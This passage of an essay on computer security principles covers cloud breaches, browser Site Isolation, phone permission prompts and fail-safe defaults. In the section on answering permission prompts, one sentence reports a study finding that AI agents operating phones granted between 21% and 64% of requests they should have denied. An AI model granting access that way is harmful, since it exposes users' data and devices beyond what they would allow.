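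Serverless programs need something lighter, because many of them run for less than a second. Amazon's Firecracker runs them in very small virtual machines with only the few emulated devices they need. AWS says that one can start running a customer's code in as little as 125 milliseconds and adds as little as 5 megabytes of memory. That delay would still more than double the time taken by a program that runs for 100 milliseconds, unless the provider has a virtual machine ready. Cloudflare's Workers service avoids much of this delay and memory use by running many customers' programs inside one process, but those programs share more resources that an attacker could exploit through a side channel.

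### One secret for every database

None of these measures helps if the shared component is a service that runs above the hypervisor. *CosmosEscape* (Avrahami and Maman, 2026) described a flaw in Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service. An attacker could have used one of the service's query interfaces to obtain a secret that worked across the whole platform. With it, the attacker could have listed a particular organisation's databases, fetched the main key to any of them, and read or changed the contents. The attacker could also have accessed Microsoft's internal databases.

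Even if the hypervisor had kept every virtual machine perfectly separate, it would not have prevented this. The secret was a common mechanism that every customer depended on. It also violated least privilege, because no single request needed access to all the databases.

Avrahami and Maman work for Wiz, a security company owned by Alphabet, whose Google cloud competes with Microsoft's. But Microsoft did not dispute the flaw. It said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence that customers were affected, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026). Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same service in 2021.

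Attackers did exploit another shared Microsoft service later in the year. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Azure Flaw Exploited to Target Secrets at Norwegian Energy Firms* that they used a flaw in Azure API Management, which companies use to control access to their software interfaces. Their targets included the energy companies Equinor and Skagerak Energi, and the flaw affected other sectors too. By contrast, Hertogh and colleagues knew of no earlier realistic attack on a commercial cloud that used the kind of processor flaw they studied. On this evidence, the control services are the more pressing danger, although side channels are the purer example of a common mechanism.

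### Capital One and the firewall's role

Cloud customers also decide what their own programs may do. They usually do this through roles, which are named sets of permissions that a program can use. In 2019 one such role exposed the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada who had held or applied for credit cards from the bank Capital One. The FBI's criminal complaint, together with a letter from Amazon to Senator Ron Wyden, gives the main steps:

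1. Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, found a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured. It would pass on requests from outside to addresses that only the bank's own machines should have been able to reach.
2. She used it to reach the metadata service, which gives programs on an Amazon virtual machine temporary credentials so that programmers don't have to write permanent ones into their code. The service returned the credentials for the firewall's role.
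3. The role had permission to list the bank's storage folders, and Thompson obtained a list of more than 700.
4. The role could also read many of those folders, so she copied their contents.

The firewall was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used its own authority to carry out a stranger's request. Thompson got the credentials through this confusion, but the permissions attached to them determined what she could take. A firewall that filters web traffic has no obvious need to read credit card applications, and Capital One told the FBI that this role did not normally list the storage folders. With a narrower role, the same attack would still have produced working credentials, but they would have given her access to little data.

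This diagnosis came after the breach, but the incident also shows how two protections fared against the same intruder. Capital One had encrypted the data, but it said that the intruder's access also allowed decryption. The bank had separately replaced most Social Security numbers with stand-in values, which required a different method and different keys to reverse. The intruder could read about 140,000 Social Security numbers, but the stolen credentials did not unlock the ones that had been replaced.

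Amazon released a new version of the metadata service in November 2019. It requires a program to first make a kind of request that a misused firewall usually can't pass on. This makes the second step harder but doesn't reduce any role's permissions. The older version remained available, and AWS has since urged customers to disable it.

### Permissions that nobody uses

The broad permissions of Capital One's role were probably not unusual, although their consequences were. A 2022 report by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that 99% of more than 680,000 users, roles and services at 200 organisations had permissions they had not used for 60 days. Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permissions found that users and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held.

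Both companies were selling products to reduce the excess, and both figures sound worse than they are. A single unused permission puts a role among the 99%. Microsoft's percentage depends on how finely a cloud divides its permissions, because a role that may do anything with storage holds many of them, while a program may need only two. Some unused permissions are necessary, such as those for restoring a system after a disaster, but emergencies alone can't easily explain a gap this large.

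Cloud roles end up with excess permissions partly because there are so many to choose from. Amazon's cloud has more than ten thousand, and a programmer in a hurry can attach a ready-made policy that covers a whole service. This is a failure of psychological acceptability, because choosing only the permissions a role needs takes much more knowledge than attaching the broad policy.

When a role has too few permissions, a program breaks, and the quickest repair is to grant more than the program needs. Nobody complains about the surplus, so it stays. An administrator who later removes it gets little credit if nothing breaks, but is blamed if something does.

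Narrowing permissions is also hard to do centrally. Amazon's engineers could introduce dedicated cores once for millions of customers, but they can't know which folders a particular bank's firewall ought to read. Amazon offers a tool that drafts a narrower policy from up to 90 days of a role's recorded activity. The draft may leave out a permission needed by a job that the role runs once a year, and the administrator may not find out until the job fails.

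## Web browsers: putting each site in its own process

Reaching strangers through the web costs less than renting space beside their programs in a cloud. A visitor's browser runs whatever program a page contains. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), Barth, Jackson and Reis estimated that an attacker could get a domain name, a security certificate and a server for about $5. In an earlier study, they had attracted a quarter of a million people to a page for about $50.

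The first web pages were documents that a browser only had to display. As sites turned into programs, the browser became what Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* calls an "operating system for programs". (Chromium is the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome.) The programs come from companies and individuals who have no reason to trust one another, much like the customers of a time-sharing system. Multics could tell its customers apart by their login names, but a browser has only one user, and every page runs under that user's name. The operating system therefore can't distinguish a bank's page from a swindler's, so the browser has to keep them apart itself.

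### The same-origin policy

Browsers do this with the same-origin policy. A page's origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port number in its address. The policy lets a script read documents and stored data from its own origin but not from any other. If someone logs in to a bank in one tab and opens a malicious page in another, that page must not be able to read the account balance or the bank's cookies, which are small pieces of data that a site keeps in the browser, often to remember who has logged in.

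The policy has large exceptions because web pages usually combine parts from several sites. A page may include images and scripts from any site. It may also display another site's page in a frame, a rectangle within the page, which is how many advertisements and videos appear. The browser therefore has to allow some contact between sites while restricting what each one may read.

In 2008, Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 each ran as a single process. If a user had a bank's site and a malicious page open at once, the data from both was in the same memory, and only the browser's own checks separated them. The same process also decoded images, interpreted scripts and parsed badly written pages. An attacker who exploited a buffer overflow in the image decoder could bypass the same-origin policy, because code running inside the process could read the memory directly. In Firefox and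 Safari, that code could usually read and change the user's files too.

### Chromium's sandbox

Google's developers did not expect to remove all such errors. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) called perfect code almost impossible in a project of that size. The developers instead split the browser into two kinds of process, a division Barth and colleagues compared to the one in OpenSSH. Renderer processes, roughly one for each tab, interpret pages and run their scripts. The browser process manages files, passwords, cookies and the network.

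Each renderer runs in a sandbox. On Windows, the first system Chromium supported, the sandbox replaced the renderer's normal credentials with a restricted set that failed almost every permission check, so the renderer had to go through the browser process to reach nearly anything outside its own memory. To upload a photograph, for example, the user picks a file in a window that the browser process displays. The browser process treats that choice as permission for this renderer to upload this file, and the renderer can't read the rest of the disk. The browser process also downloads the small icon that a site shows on its tab, but sends it to a renderer for decoding so that a flaw in the image decoder can't give an attacker control of the browser process.

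To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took every flaw fixed in Internet Explorer, Firefox or Safari in the year to July 2008 and worked out which part of Chromium would have contained it.

| Location in Chromium | All flaws | Flaws that let an attacker run code |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | 87 | 38 |
| Browser process | 33 | 11 |
| Unclassified | 9 | 5 |
| **Total** | **129** | **54** |

The sandbox would have contained 38 of the 54 most serious flaws, or 70%. Of the 11 flaws in the browser process, eight came from passing unchecked input to the operating system. Another sandbox would probably not have helped with those, because some part of the browser has to make the requests. The designers were classifying other companies' mistakes and could have favoured their own product. They acknowledged that counting flaws is an imperfect measure, since one Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30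 separate bugs.

A flaw in Chromium provides better evidence. After building the sandbox, the developers learned that a library they used for reading XML, a common data format, would fetch any address a page named and insert the contents into the page. The browser process blocked their test attack from reading a file on the user's disk, although nobody had designed that check with this flaw in mind. But it did let the attack fetch pages from other websites.

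In the 2008 design, the browser process did not try to work out which site a renderer was acting for, and left the renderer alone to enforce the same-origin policy. An attacker who took over one renderer could therefore obtain the cookies for every site and all the saved passwords. Plug-ins such as Flash were also a weakness, because by default they ran outside the sandbox with all of the user's rights.

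Barth and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and accepted them to stay compatible with existing sites. Several research browsers already separated sites more strictly, but they broke pages that people used. One of them, the OP browser, could not have run Gmail. Checking less in the browser process also kept its security rules simpler, though that process still had about 700,000 lines of code, compared with about a million in the renderer.

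### A bank in a frame

Charles Reis, who had worked on the 2008 design, later helped to close the gap between sites. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, described how Chrome came to give each site its own renderer processes. Suppose a malicious page contains a frame that displays a bank's website, and the user is logged in to the bank. Previously, both documents would have been in one renderer. With Site Isolation, Chrome handles them as follows:

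1. The browser process works out the malicious page's site from its address and locks a renderer to that site.
2. When the page requests the frame, the browser process sees that the bank is a different site. It finds or starts a renderer locked to the bank, and the bank's document loads only there.
3. The malicious page's renderer gets a placeholder for the frame. A script can use the placeholder to send the bank's page a message, which the browser process delivers, but the placeholder contains nothing from the bank's document.
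4. Each renderer draws its own part of the page. A separate process combines the parts on the screen, so the malicious page's renderer never receives a picture of the bank's.

The attacker could try to get the data without a frame, by having the page request a bank statement as if it were an image. The browser couldn't display the statement, but it would still have reached the attacker's renderer. Chrome therefore filters responses before they reach a renderer. If a response from another site is labeled as a web page or a data file, the filter checks whether the start of its contents matches the label. If it does, and the other site has not explicitly allowed the access, the filter withholds the response.

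The filter checks the contents because many sites label their files wrongly. Blocking on the label alone would have stopped 20% of responses, including scripts that pages needed, whereas the filter stops less than 1%. When it can't confirm what a response is, it lets the response through. Reis and colleagues call this a "default-allow policy", the reverse of fail-safe defaults, and say they put compatibility first. A bank can get stricter treatment by adding an instruction to its responses. The filter does not cover images and video from other sites.

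An attacker who controls a renderer can also send false requests to the browser process, for instance by claiming to be the bank and requesting its cookies. The browser process ignores the claim and checks which site it locked that renderer to. It blocks access to any other site's cookies, passwords or stored data, and to permissions the user gave another site, such as microphone access. A renderer that is working properly would not make such a request, so the browser process can shut down one that does. Complete mediation requires identifying the source of each request, and in the 2008 design the browser process could identify the renderer but not the site behind it.

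Chrome's locks are somewhat coarser than the same-origin policy. A site is the protocol plus the registered domain name, so Google Maps can share a renderer with other pages under Google's domain. Up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets pages within a site change their origin while running, and a lock on each origin would have broken those pages. The renderer's own checks are still the only barrier between two origins of the same site.

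### Five years of work, and Spectre

The project took five years. About 350 people contributed, adding or changing some 450,000 lines of code. Much of this went into features designed for pages that ran in a single process. The command for finding a word on a page, for example, used to search every frame in memory. Now the browser process has to collect results from several renderers without revealing to one site whether the word appears in another site's frame.

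In October 2018, Reis and colleagues measured how putting each site in its own process affected Chrome on users' own computers. The median number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, and Chrome's total memory use rose by 9% to 13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to start appearing. The delay was greater when people went back to a page they had just left, because Chrome could no longer start the process while waiting for the network. Laboratory tests of single pages showed much larger increases in memory use, including 89% for one page that needed ten renderers. The increase was smaller for real users because they had several tabs open, and tabs showing the same site could share a renderer.

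In January 2018, while this work was under way, researchers disclosed Spectre, the family of processor flaws that also affected cloud services. A script can use Spectre to read any memory in its own process, so a malicious page could steal data from another site in the same process even if the browser had no bugs. Google had begun Site Isolation as a defence against bugs, but Spectre made it urgent, and the company turned it on in mid-2018 before finishing the checks in the browser process. Those checks were not needed against Spectre because they stop false requests, which an attacker who can only read memory cannot send.

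Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) reported that 99% of desktop users had Site Isolation by that July. Google held back the other 1% to compare performance. By the time of the 2019 paper, all desktop and laptop users had it.

Browser makers had first responded to Spectre, which depends on timing, by giving scripts less precise clocks and changing how they compiled scripts. But attackers could build other clocks, and the compiler changes slowed some programs by up to 15% without covering every variant. Once Chrome had separated the sites, it could restore the precise clocks and drop the compiler changes. This is a good argument for least common mechanism, because a script that can read all the memory in its process gains little if that memory holds no other site's data. However, some related attacks read across process boundaries, and only the operating system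 and the hardware can stop those.

Site Isolation also achieved Google's original goal of stopping flaws in Chrome from letting one page read another site's documents. People reported 94 flaws of this kind between 2014 and 2018, and the new design blocks them, apart from the exceptions above. Google received two such reports in the six months after the release, compared with nine in the six months before. These are small numbers, and researchers may have stopped looking for flaws that had become less useful. Some found other flaws, including 14 that exposed images or video, which the design had never protected. Others found ways around the locks. Nasko Oskov, one of the designers, told PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* in late 2019 that the team had recently fixed bypasses in several features, including one for handling payments.

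Barth and colleagues had identified the weakness in print years before the 94 reports, so nobody had to search for a violated principle afterward. Most of the evidence from Multics and GCOS III did not meet that standard. The reports describe flaws, though, and don't show how often criminals used them.

### Partial isolation on phones

Running extra processes is harder on a phone. It has less memory, and its operating system closes renderers that the user isn't looking at, which leaves fewer for sites to share. Since September 2019, Chrome on Android has therefore isolated only the sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. This covers most of the data worth stealing, provided that Chrome recognises the login. The protection is also weaker on Android. Chromium's overview, *Site Isolation*, still describes the checks that shut down a misbehaving renderer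 as limited to desktop computers.

Mozilla began a similar project for Firefox in April 2018. Firefox had been running all websites in up to eight shared processes. Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze, quoted in The Hacker News (2021), said that only separate operating-system processes could provide the memory protection that Spectre made necessary. Desktop users began to receive the new design in 2021.

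On phones, Mozilla announced protection that the release version of its browser did not provide. *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2026) said in January that version 147 had the same safeguards as the desktop browser. In a forum thread later in the year, Mozilla (2026) said that the release version used the new architecture but had isolation turned off. Users could join a test that isolated only sites Firefox classified as "high value". One tester complained that it slowed the phone and drained the battery. Mozilla's staff said in September that they wanted isolation on by default. In November, one user reported that the test had vanished from version 159, and another asked whether isolation had become the default, but neither had received an answer in the thread.

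Safari is further behind. Apple's engineers planned the change to WebKit, Safari's engine, in three steps: separate the sites, fix whatever that broke, then recover the lost speed. WebKit's *Site Isolation* puts them on the second step in January 2025 and sums up most of the remaining bugs as "we used to follow a pointer to another frame and now we can't". In May 2026, Liu (2026) proposed on WebKit's bug tracker a way to test the engine as if isolation were on by default, which implies that it was not. The September announcement of Safari 27 (WebKit, 2026) has no entry for isolation in its list of contents. Safari runs pages in sandboxed processes, but unless Apple has turned isolation on without giving it a heading, a bank's frame can still share a process with the page around it, eight years after Chrome separated them on desktops.

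Each of the three browser makers had to take apart an engine whose programmers had assumed for years that a whole page ran in one process. The makers chose much the same design, so a disagreement about principles is unlikely to explain the delay.

### Which principles the designers cited

Neither Chrome paper cites Saltzer and Schroeder. The 2008 paper cites OpenSSH's privilege separation and credits the file-picking window to DarpaBrowser, an experimental browser built on capabilities, so at least some of the ideas reached Chrome through later software.

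Three of the principles still appear in substance. Barth and colleagues write that the browser process must not "grant more privileges than are necessary", which is the principle of least privilege, though they don't name it. They justify leaving the same-origin policy to the renderer partly because this made the browser process's security rules simpler, which is an argument from economy of mechanism. They also wanted to spare users constant security prompts, in line with psychological acceptability.

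Readers have to infer the other principles. The checks on each renderer's requests look like complete mediation, and separate memory for each site looks like least common mechanism, but the designers argue from particular attacks rather than general rules. Chromium's source code is public, but neither paper defends that as a security measure. Separation of privilege has no clear counterpart, since neither paper describes an access that needs two independent approvals. These matches are weak evidence that the principles influenced the design, because engineers who considered only the attacks could have arrived at the same one.

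## Phone apps and usable security: who decides what a program may do

Chrome's designers tried to spare users constant security questions, but phone makers chose to ask them, so protection on a phone depends heavily on psychological acceptability. Smith thought this principle was "honored more in breach than observance". Multics was an early breach, although its designers had listed the principle among their aims. Saltzer recalled in his 2010 speech that users could not understand most of its security mechanisms and set them to interfere as little as possible with their work.

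Saltzer and Kaashoek later restated the principle as "least astonishment", which Smith found clearer because surprise is easier to describe than acceptability. But designers are poor judges of what will surprise other people. Finding out requires watching people use the system, which few security researchers had done until the late 1990s.

### Twelve people and an encryption program

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting email. They chose it because its interface was good by ordinary standards. PGP gives each person a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key will decrypt it.

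The twelve participants were all experienced email users, but none could explain the difference between the two kinds of key beforehand. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send five colleagues a secret itinerary, encrypted and signed. This meant creating a pair of keys, publishing the public one and fetching the colleagues' public keys.

Four of the twelve succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read it, and only two of the seven corrected the mistake in time. Another participant created a new key pair for each colleague.

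Twelve people are too few for precise percentages. Whitten and Tygar also made the task harder by giving one colleague an older type of key that needed separate handling. The older key doesn't explain the most common mistake, which was encrypting with one's own key, because people made that mistake before the older key mattered.

Whitten and Tygar concluded that security software needs its own standard of usability. People sit down to send email, not to manage security, so they won't study the security software first. They also can't safely learn it by trial and error, because once a secret is exposed, nobody can be sure it wasn't read. All three participants who exposed the itinerary did so while exploring the program.

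Under their definition, security software is usable if the people expected to use it know which security tasks they need to perform, can work out how, don't make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. Researchers can test each condition by observing users, so the definition made psychological acceptability measurable.

Whitten and Tygar had found very little earlier research on the subject. BuzzFeed News calls their paper "a seminal work in the field of usable security" and describes a follow-up study, more than fifteen years later, that tested a newer program, Mailvelope, on pairs of people. Nine pairs failed, and only one of those nine exchanged public keys. One participant would have given up after five minutes and telephoned instead.

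### A user ID for every app

On a traditional desktop computer, a program runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so a game can read that person's tax returns. Android, which is built on Linux, gives each app its own Unix user ID with few privileges. The kernel's permission checks, which originally kept users out of one another's files, therefore also keep a game out of a banking app's files. Apps on Apple's iOS share a user ID, but a sandbox confines each one to its own part of the file system.

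An app that needs something outside its own files, such as the user's contacts, has to request it. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes how this worked on Android. The app calls a library function, which passes the request to a privileged system process. That process checks whether the app has the right permission before supplying the data. A check in the library would not be enough, because the app can bypass the library and contact the system process directly.

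Android's programmers put permission checks in many parts of the system's code rather than at a single point, so complete mediation depended on their remembering every one. The Linux kernel itself enforced a few permissions, including internet access.

These checks enforce a decision that the user has to make. Google and Apple can't know whether a particular person wants a particular game to have their location, so they ask. According to *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), Android lets the user refuse a request, allow it once or allow it from then on. The basic choice on iOS is to refuse or allow, with "allow once" added for location. Apple requires developers to give a reason, which appears in the prompt, while Google only recommends an explanation in some cases. For photos and contacts, both systems offer pickers, which give an app only the items the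 user selects.

### A list at installation

When a user installed an app, Android versions before 6.0 listed the permissions it requested. The user could accept the whole list or do without the app. This could protect users only if developers kept their lists short and users read them.

Felt and colleagues analysed 940 apps and found that about a third requested permissions their code did not use. Most of these apps were close to least privilege: 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Many of the errors came from developers' confusion. Of the apps that requested camera permission unnecessarily, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which already had permission. The researchers' tests found 1,259 functions that required a permission, while Google's documentation gave the required permissions for 78 functions.

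The test measured only whether an app used a permission, so a flashlight app that collected its users' locations for advertisers would have passed, even if the users would not have wanted that.

Users did worse than developers. In autumn 2011, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched others install an app in person (*Android Permissions*). About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers recorded in person, ten did not know the permissions list existed.

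Only 3% of people who completed an online quiz answered all three questions about permissions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though about half the answers included at least one correct option. Android's wording also misled people. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and nearly a third of those asked about it thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card.

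The list did help some people. A fifth of those interviewed could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

### A question at first use

In 2015, Android 6.0 adopted the approach iOS already used. The phone shows a permission request when an app first tries to use a protected resource, so the user has some idea of what the app is doing.

Asking users to approve every request would be unworkable. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded what their apps did. Apps requested the kinds of data that might justify a prompt, such as location and text messages, 213 times per person per hour, or about once every 17 seconds.

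The phone therefore stores the user's first answer and reuses it, even after circumstances change. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of shortcut. A person who lets an app use their location to find a nearby restaurant has also let it check their location overnight. In the field study, about 75% of accesses to protected resources, including harmless ones, happened when the user had no sign that the app was running.

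Wijesekera and colleagues then showed the participants screenshots from moments when an app had requested sensitive data. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one, and together they would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they considered. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data.

In a longer study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues asked 131 people about requests that had just occurred on their own phones. They would have refused 60%. Reusing each person's first answer matched their wishes 84% of the time, compared with 25% for approval at installation. The 25% is puzzling, because approving everything should have matched their wishes for the 40% of requests they would not have refused. The figures may cover different sets of requests.

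Participants in both studies also lost nothing by refusing, because their answers did not affect the apps. They might have refused less often if refusing had meant losing a feature.

Developers lose the advantage of asking at first use if they ask too early. *User Understanding of Privacy Permissions in Mobile Augmented Reality* (2025) lists 13 popular apps that place digital images over a camera view or do something similar. Four of them, including Google Maps and Snapchat, requested permissions during setup, before the user had tried the feature that needed them. A fifth asked partly during setup and partly at use.

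### Habit or judgement

If people approve every request just to get on with what they were doing, prompts give them little control. There were signs of this with the installation list. Of the ten people in the 2011 interviews who knew about the list but ignored it, three said they used to read it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, write that users often grant permissions simply to "click away" the request.

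Studies of real decisions suggest that habit is only part of the explanation. Cao, Xia and colleagues followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days each. Participants were more than twice as likely to deny unexpected requests as expected ones, whereas people approving purely by habit would have denied both at the same rate.

*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017) asked 157 people for their reasons immediately after each permission decision. Participants reported being comfortable with 90% of the permissions they had granted, and may have granted the other 10% reluctantly. The true share of reluctant grants could be higher, since people may not like to admit that they just agreed to something they didn't want.

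People seem to use their judgement, but they often have poor information. Wang and colleagues tested 600 popular apps from the Chinese market and recorded 1,031 permission requests. Developers had given no explanation for 15% of them. Of the explanations they did give, 28% left out some of the app's uses of the data, particularly uses by code from other companies. The developers of one navigation app said it needed location to plan routes and find nearby vehicles, but an advertising component from ByteDance was also reading the location in the background.

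The advertising component could do this because it inherited the app's permissions. Android separates apps from one another but not the parts within an app, much as browsers once ran several sites in one process. A user who wants directions can't share their location with the navigation code while withholding it from the advertiser. The 28% figure is probably an underestimate because the researchers may not have triggered every use of the data, though it covers only one country's market.

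Letting software answer permission prompts might reduce the burden on users. Wijesekera and colleagues built a program that learned from a person's earlier decisions and the circumstances of each request, and it correctly predicted the person's answers 96.8% of the time. But *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that general-purpose AI agents that operate phones granted between 21% and 64% of the requests they should have denied, depending on the model.

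### Permissions that arrive with an update

Google also reduces the number of prompts by grouping related permissions. Once a user has granted one permission in a group, a later version of the app can gain others in that group without another prompt. An app that reads text messages to find login codes could also send messages to premium-rate numbers after an update.

Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, compared successive versions of 2.24 million Android apps. In 17% of them, a later version added a permission from a group that the app was already using. They then installed test apps on phones running Android 16 and confirmed that the system silently granted such additions in all nine groups they tried. Users can't always revoke the added permission on its own, because the settings have a single switch for photos and videos.

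The 17% covers cases where a silent change was possible. Fewer users will have experienced one, because the change is silent only if the user has already granted a permission in the same group. For almost a quarter of the apps that added permissions, the two versions also came from different app stores, so it is possible that nobody updated from one to the other. The yearly number of apps that added permissions has fallen sharply since about 2016.

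Google justifies this by saying that people tire of prompts, which is an argument from psychological acceptability. But Akanji and colleagues found that telling users about the additions need not be a great burden. They ran a program that did so on a phone with 214 apps, and it produced 23 notifications in 96 days, about one every four days. They used only one phone and did not test whether users would read the notifications.

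### Access for one session, or to one photo

Android 11 introduced one-time permissions, like "allow once" on iOS. This deals with the restaurant example, because the app needs new permission to use the person's location another day. The drawback is more prompts, which may encourage the habit of approving them.

Android 11 also began withdrawing permissions from apps that people had stopped using. Cloud administrators hesitate to remove unused permissions because a job that runs once a year might fail. The risk is smaller on a phone, where the app can prompt the user for permission again.

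Pickers let users give an app chosen items without granting it permission to read the whole collection. When someone adds a profile picture, for example, the app opens the system's photo picker, which displays the user's photos without letting the app see them. The user taps one, and the system gives the app access to that photo.

When a user chooses a photo for an app, the phone treats the choice as permission. This meets least privilege more closely than a prompt can, because the app gets exactly what the task requires. It also suits people who aren't thinking about security, since they have to choose a photo anyway. Chrome's file-picking window and Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy use the same idea. The phone's camera app already offered something like this in 2011, because other apps could open it to let the user take a picture without having camera permission themselves.

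Google has extended the approach in stages. Android 13 split access to media into separate permissions for images, video and audio, and Android 14 let users share selected photos with an app that had asked for the whole collection. A contact picker similarly lets users share a single entry from their address book.

Pickers work only when a person is there to choose something. Wijesekera and colleagues objected that a phone can't tie every access to an action on the screen, because apps use data too often and many legitimate uses start without any action by the user. A navigation app needs a new location every few seconds, and a backup app has to copy photos while the phone's owner is asleep.

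## Products that ship locked or open: fail-safe defaults

Phones prompt their owners to grant permissions, but many other products have settings that their owners never choose and may not know exist, so those products keep their factory settings. Whoever picks these settings therefore decides who can reach the data and devices of millions of people. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a manufacturer should ship a product closed and let its owners open what they need, but for years many manufacturers shipped their products open.

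### One firewall, two kinds of list

A firewall controls which connections from a network may reach a computer's programs. Suppose a shop's computer runs three programs that accept connections: a web server for customers, a file-sharing service for staff inside the shop, and a remote-control program a technician installed two years ago. The owner can give the firewall a list of what to let in from the internet or a list of what to keep out, but she has forgotten the remote-control program and will leave it off either list.

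| Program | She lists what is allowed (the web server) | She lists what is forbidden (file sharing) |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Open | Open |
| File sharing | Closed | Closed |
| Forgotten remote-control program | Closed | Open |

A list of allowed programs and a list of blocked programs differ only in how they treat a program that whoever wrote the list forgot. The list of blocked programs leaves it open, and nobody will complain. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access by default because such errors go unnoticed. The difference grows with time, because every program installed later starts out closed under the first list and open under the second.

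Some systems mix the two. Windows lets users attach a "deny" right to a file, which quickly cancels a permission the file inherited from its folder. Smith thinks simply refusing access by default is easier to understand, because it can be complicated to work out what a mixture allows.

### Why sellers left things open

A camera that refuses connections until its owner configures it leads to support calls and returns, while one that accepts them works minutes after it leaves the box. Customers also often ignored security features for fear of breaking something, according to Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2*. The fear was reasonable, because some programs no longer worked fully after Microsoft tightened its defaults in 2004. *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (Manion and McDowell, 2004) referred readers to a list of affected programs.

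An open default often harms people other than the product's maker and owner. An attacker who takes over a camera may use it to attack a stranger's website, and because the camera still works, neither its maker nor its owner has much reason to act. This explanation is based on incentives rather than on counts of support calls, but it fits what happened with home devices in 2016.

### Windows turns its firewall on

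Windows XP shipped with its firewall switched off. On 11 August 2003, the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in how Windows handled requests from other computers. Microsoft had released a patch in mid-July, but a computer without it could catch the worm even if its user did nothing. On 14 August, Bekker (2003) reported in *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* that Microsoft would turn the firewall on in new copies of Windows XP.

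Existing users got the change in August 2004 with an update called Service Pack 2. In *Part 2* of Microsoft's guide to the update, Andersen and Abella (2004) explained that many people had found the firewall too difficult to turn on. The update turned it on for every network connection, including any added later. It also closed a gap at start-up, when the network used to run briefly before the firewall started.

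The new firewall used a list of what was allowed. When a program began waiting for connections, Windows checked the list for its name. If the name was missing, the program stayed blocked and Windows prompted the user for a decision, though only an administrator could unblock it. Forgetting to list a program therefore led to a prompt, with the same risk of hasty approval as a permission prompt on a phone.

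Andersen and Abella wrote that a firewall on by default would have greatly reduced the impact of the Blaster worm, even on unpatched computers. Seltzer (2004), in *Don't Toss That Personal Firewall*, thought the same of the Sasser and Slammer worms. He also recalled Microsoft's point that users who had turned the firewall on were safe from these attacks. The comparison is useful because users with the firewall on and users with it off ran the same Windows and faced the same worms.

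It doesn't measure the effect of the 2004 firewall change, though. The same update disabled two rarely used network services and stopped ordinary users from starting certain programs on other people's computers. It also split the service that managed such requests into one part with full system rights and another without them. Any later fall in worm infections therefore couldn't be attributed to the firewall alone.

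### Office blocks macros from the internet

Office documents can contain macros, small programs that automate tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. Criminals emailed people documents with macros that installed malware. Office did not run these macros immediately, but the recipient could start them with one click on a button marked "Enable Content".

Microsoft announced in February 2022 that it would remove this button for files from the internet. Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files that arrive through a browser or by email. Office now blocks macros in labelled documents, and a user who wants to run them has to open the file's properties and tick a box. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* dates the first trial to April 2022. Microsoft withdrew the block in July, as Sophos' *That didn't last* reported, and began releasing it again on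 27 July. The slowest-updating corporate versions of Word and Excel received it in January 2023, and Microsoft Project received it only in August 2024.

Security companies measured a large effect. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reported that attackers' use of macros fell about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. CyberScoop (2023) quoted Proofpoint's later finding that macros had "barely made an appearance" that year. IBM reported that spam emails carrying documents with malicious macros fell 93% over a year.

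Proofpoint's figure is oddly timed, because the period it covers ends before the July release. In October 2021, Microsoft had announced a separate block on an older kind of Excel macro, which may explain part of the fall. Attackers also seem to have begun changing their methods as soon as they knew the July change was coming.

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre warned in June 2022 that criminals were turning to web-page attachments, shortcut files and disk images (NCSC Ireland (2022)). A disk image is a single file that holds a whole file system. Windows could label the image on arrival but leave the files inside unlabelled, and Office's new rule depends on the label. In this respect the rule works as a list of what is forbidden, because a document without the label gets the older, looser treatment. Microsoft clearly made one method much less attractive, but the effect on crime as a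 whole is unknown because none of the figures measure infections.

### Databases and storage buckets

MongoDB, a popular database program, did not require a password by default, and some versions accepted connections from any network. Around the start of 2017, attackers found tens of thousands of exposed MongoDB databases, erased their contents and demanded ransoms. Version 3.6, released later that year, by default accepted connections only from the computer it ran on, but it still did not require a password.

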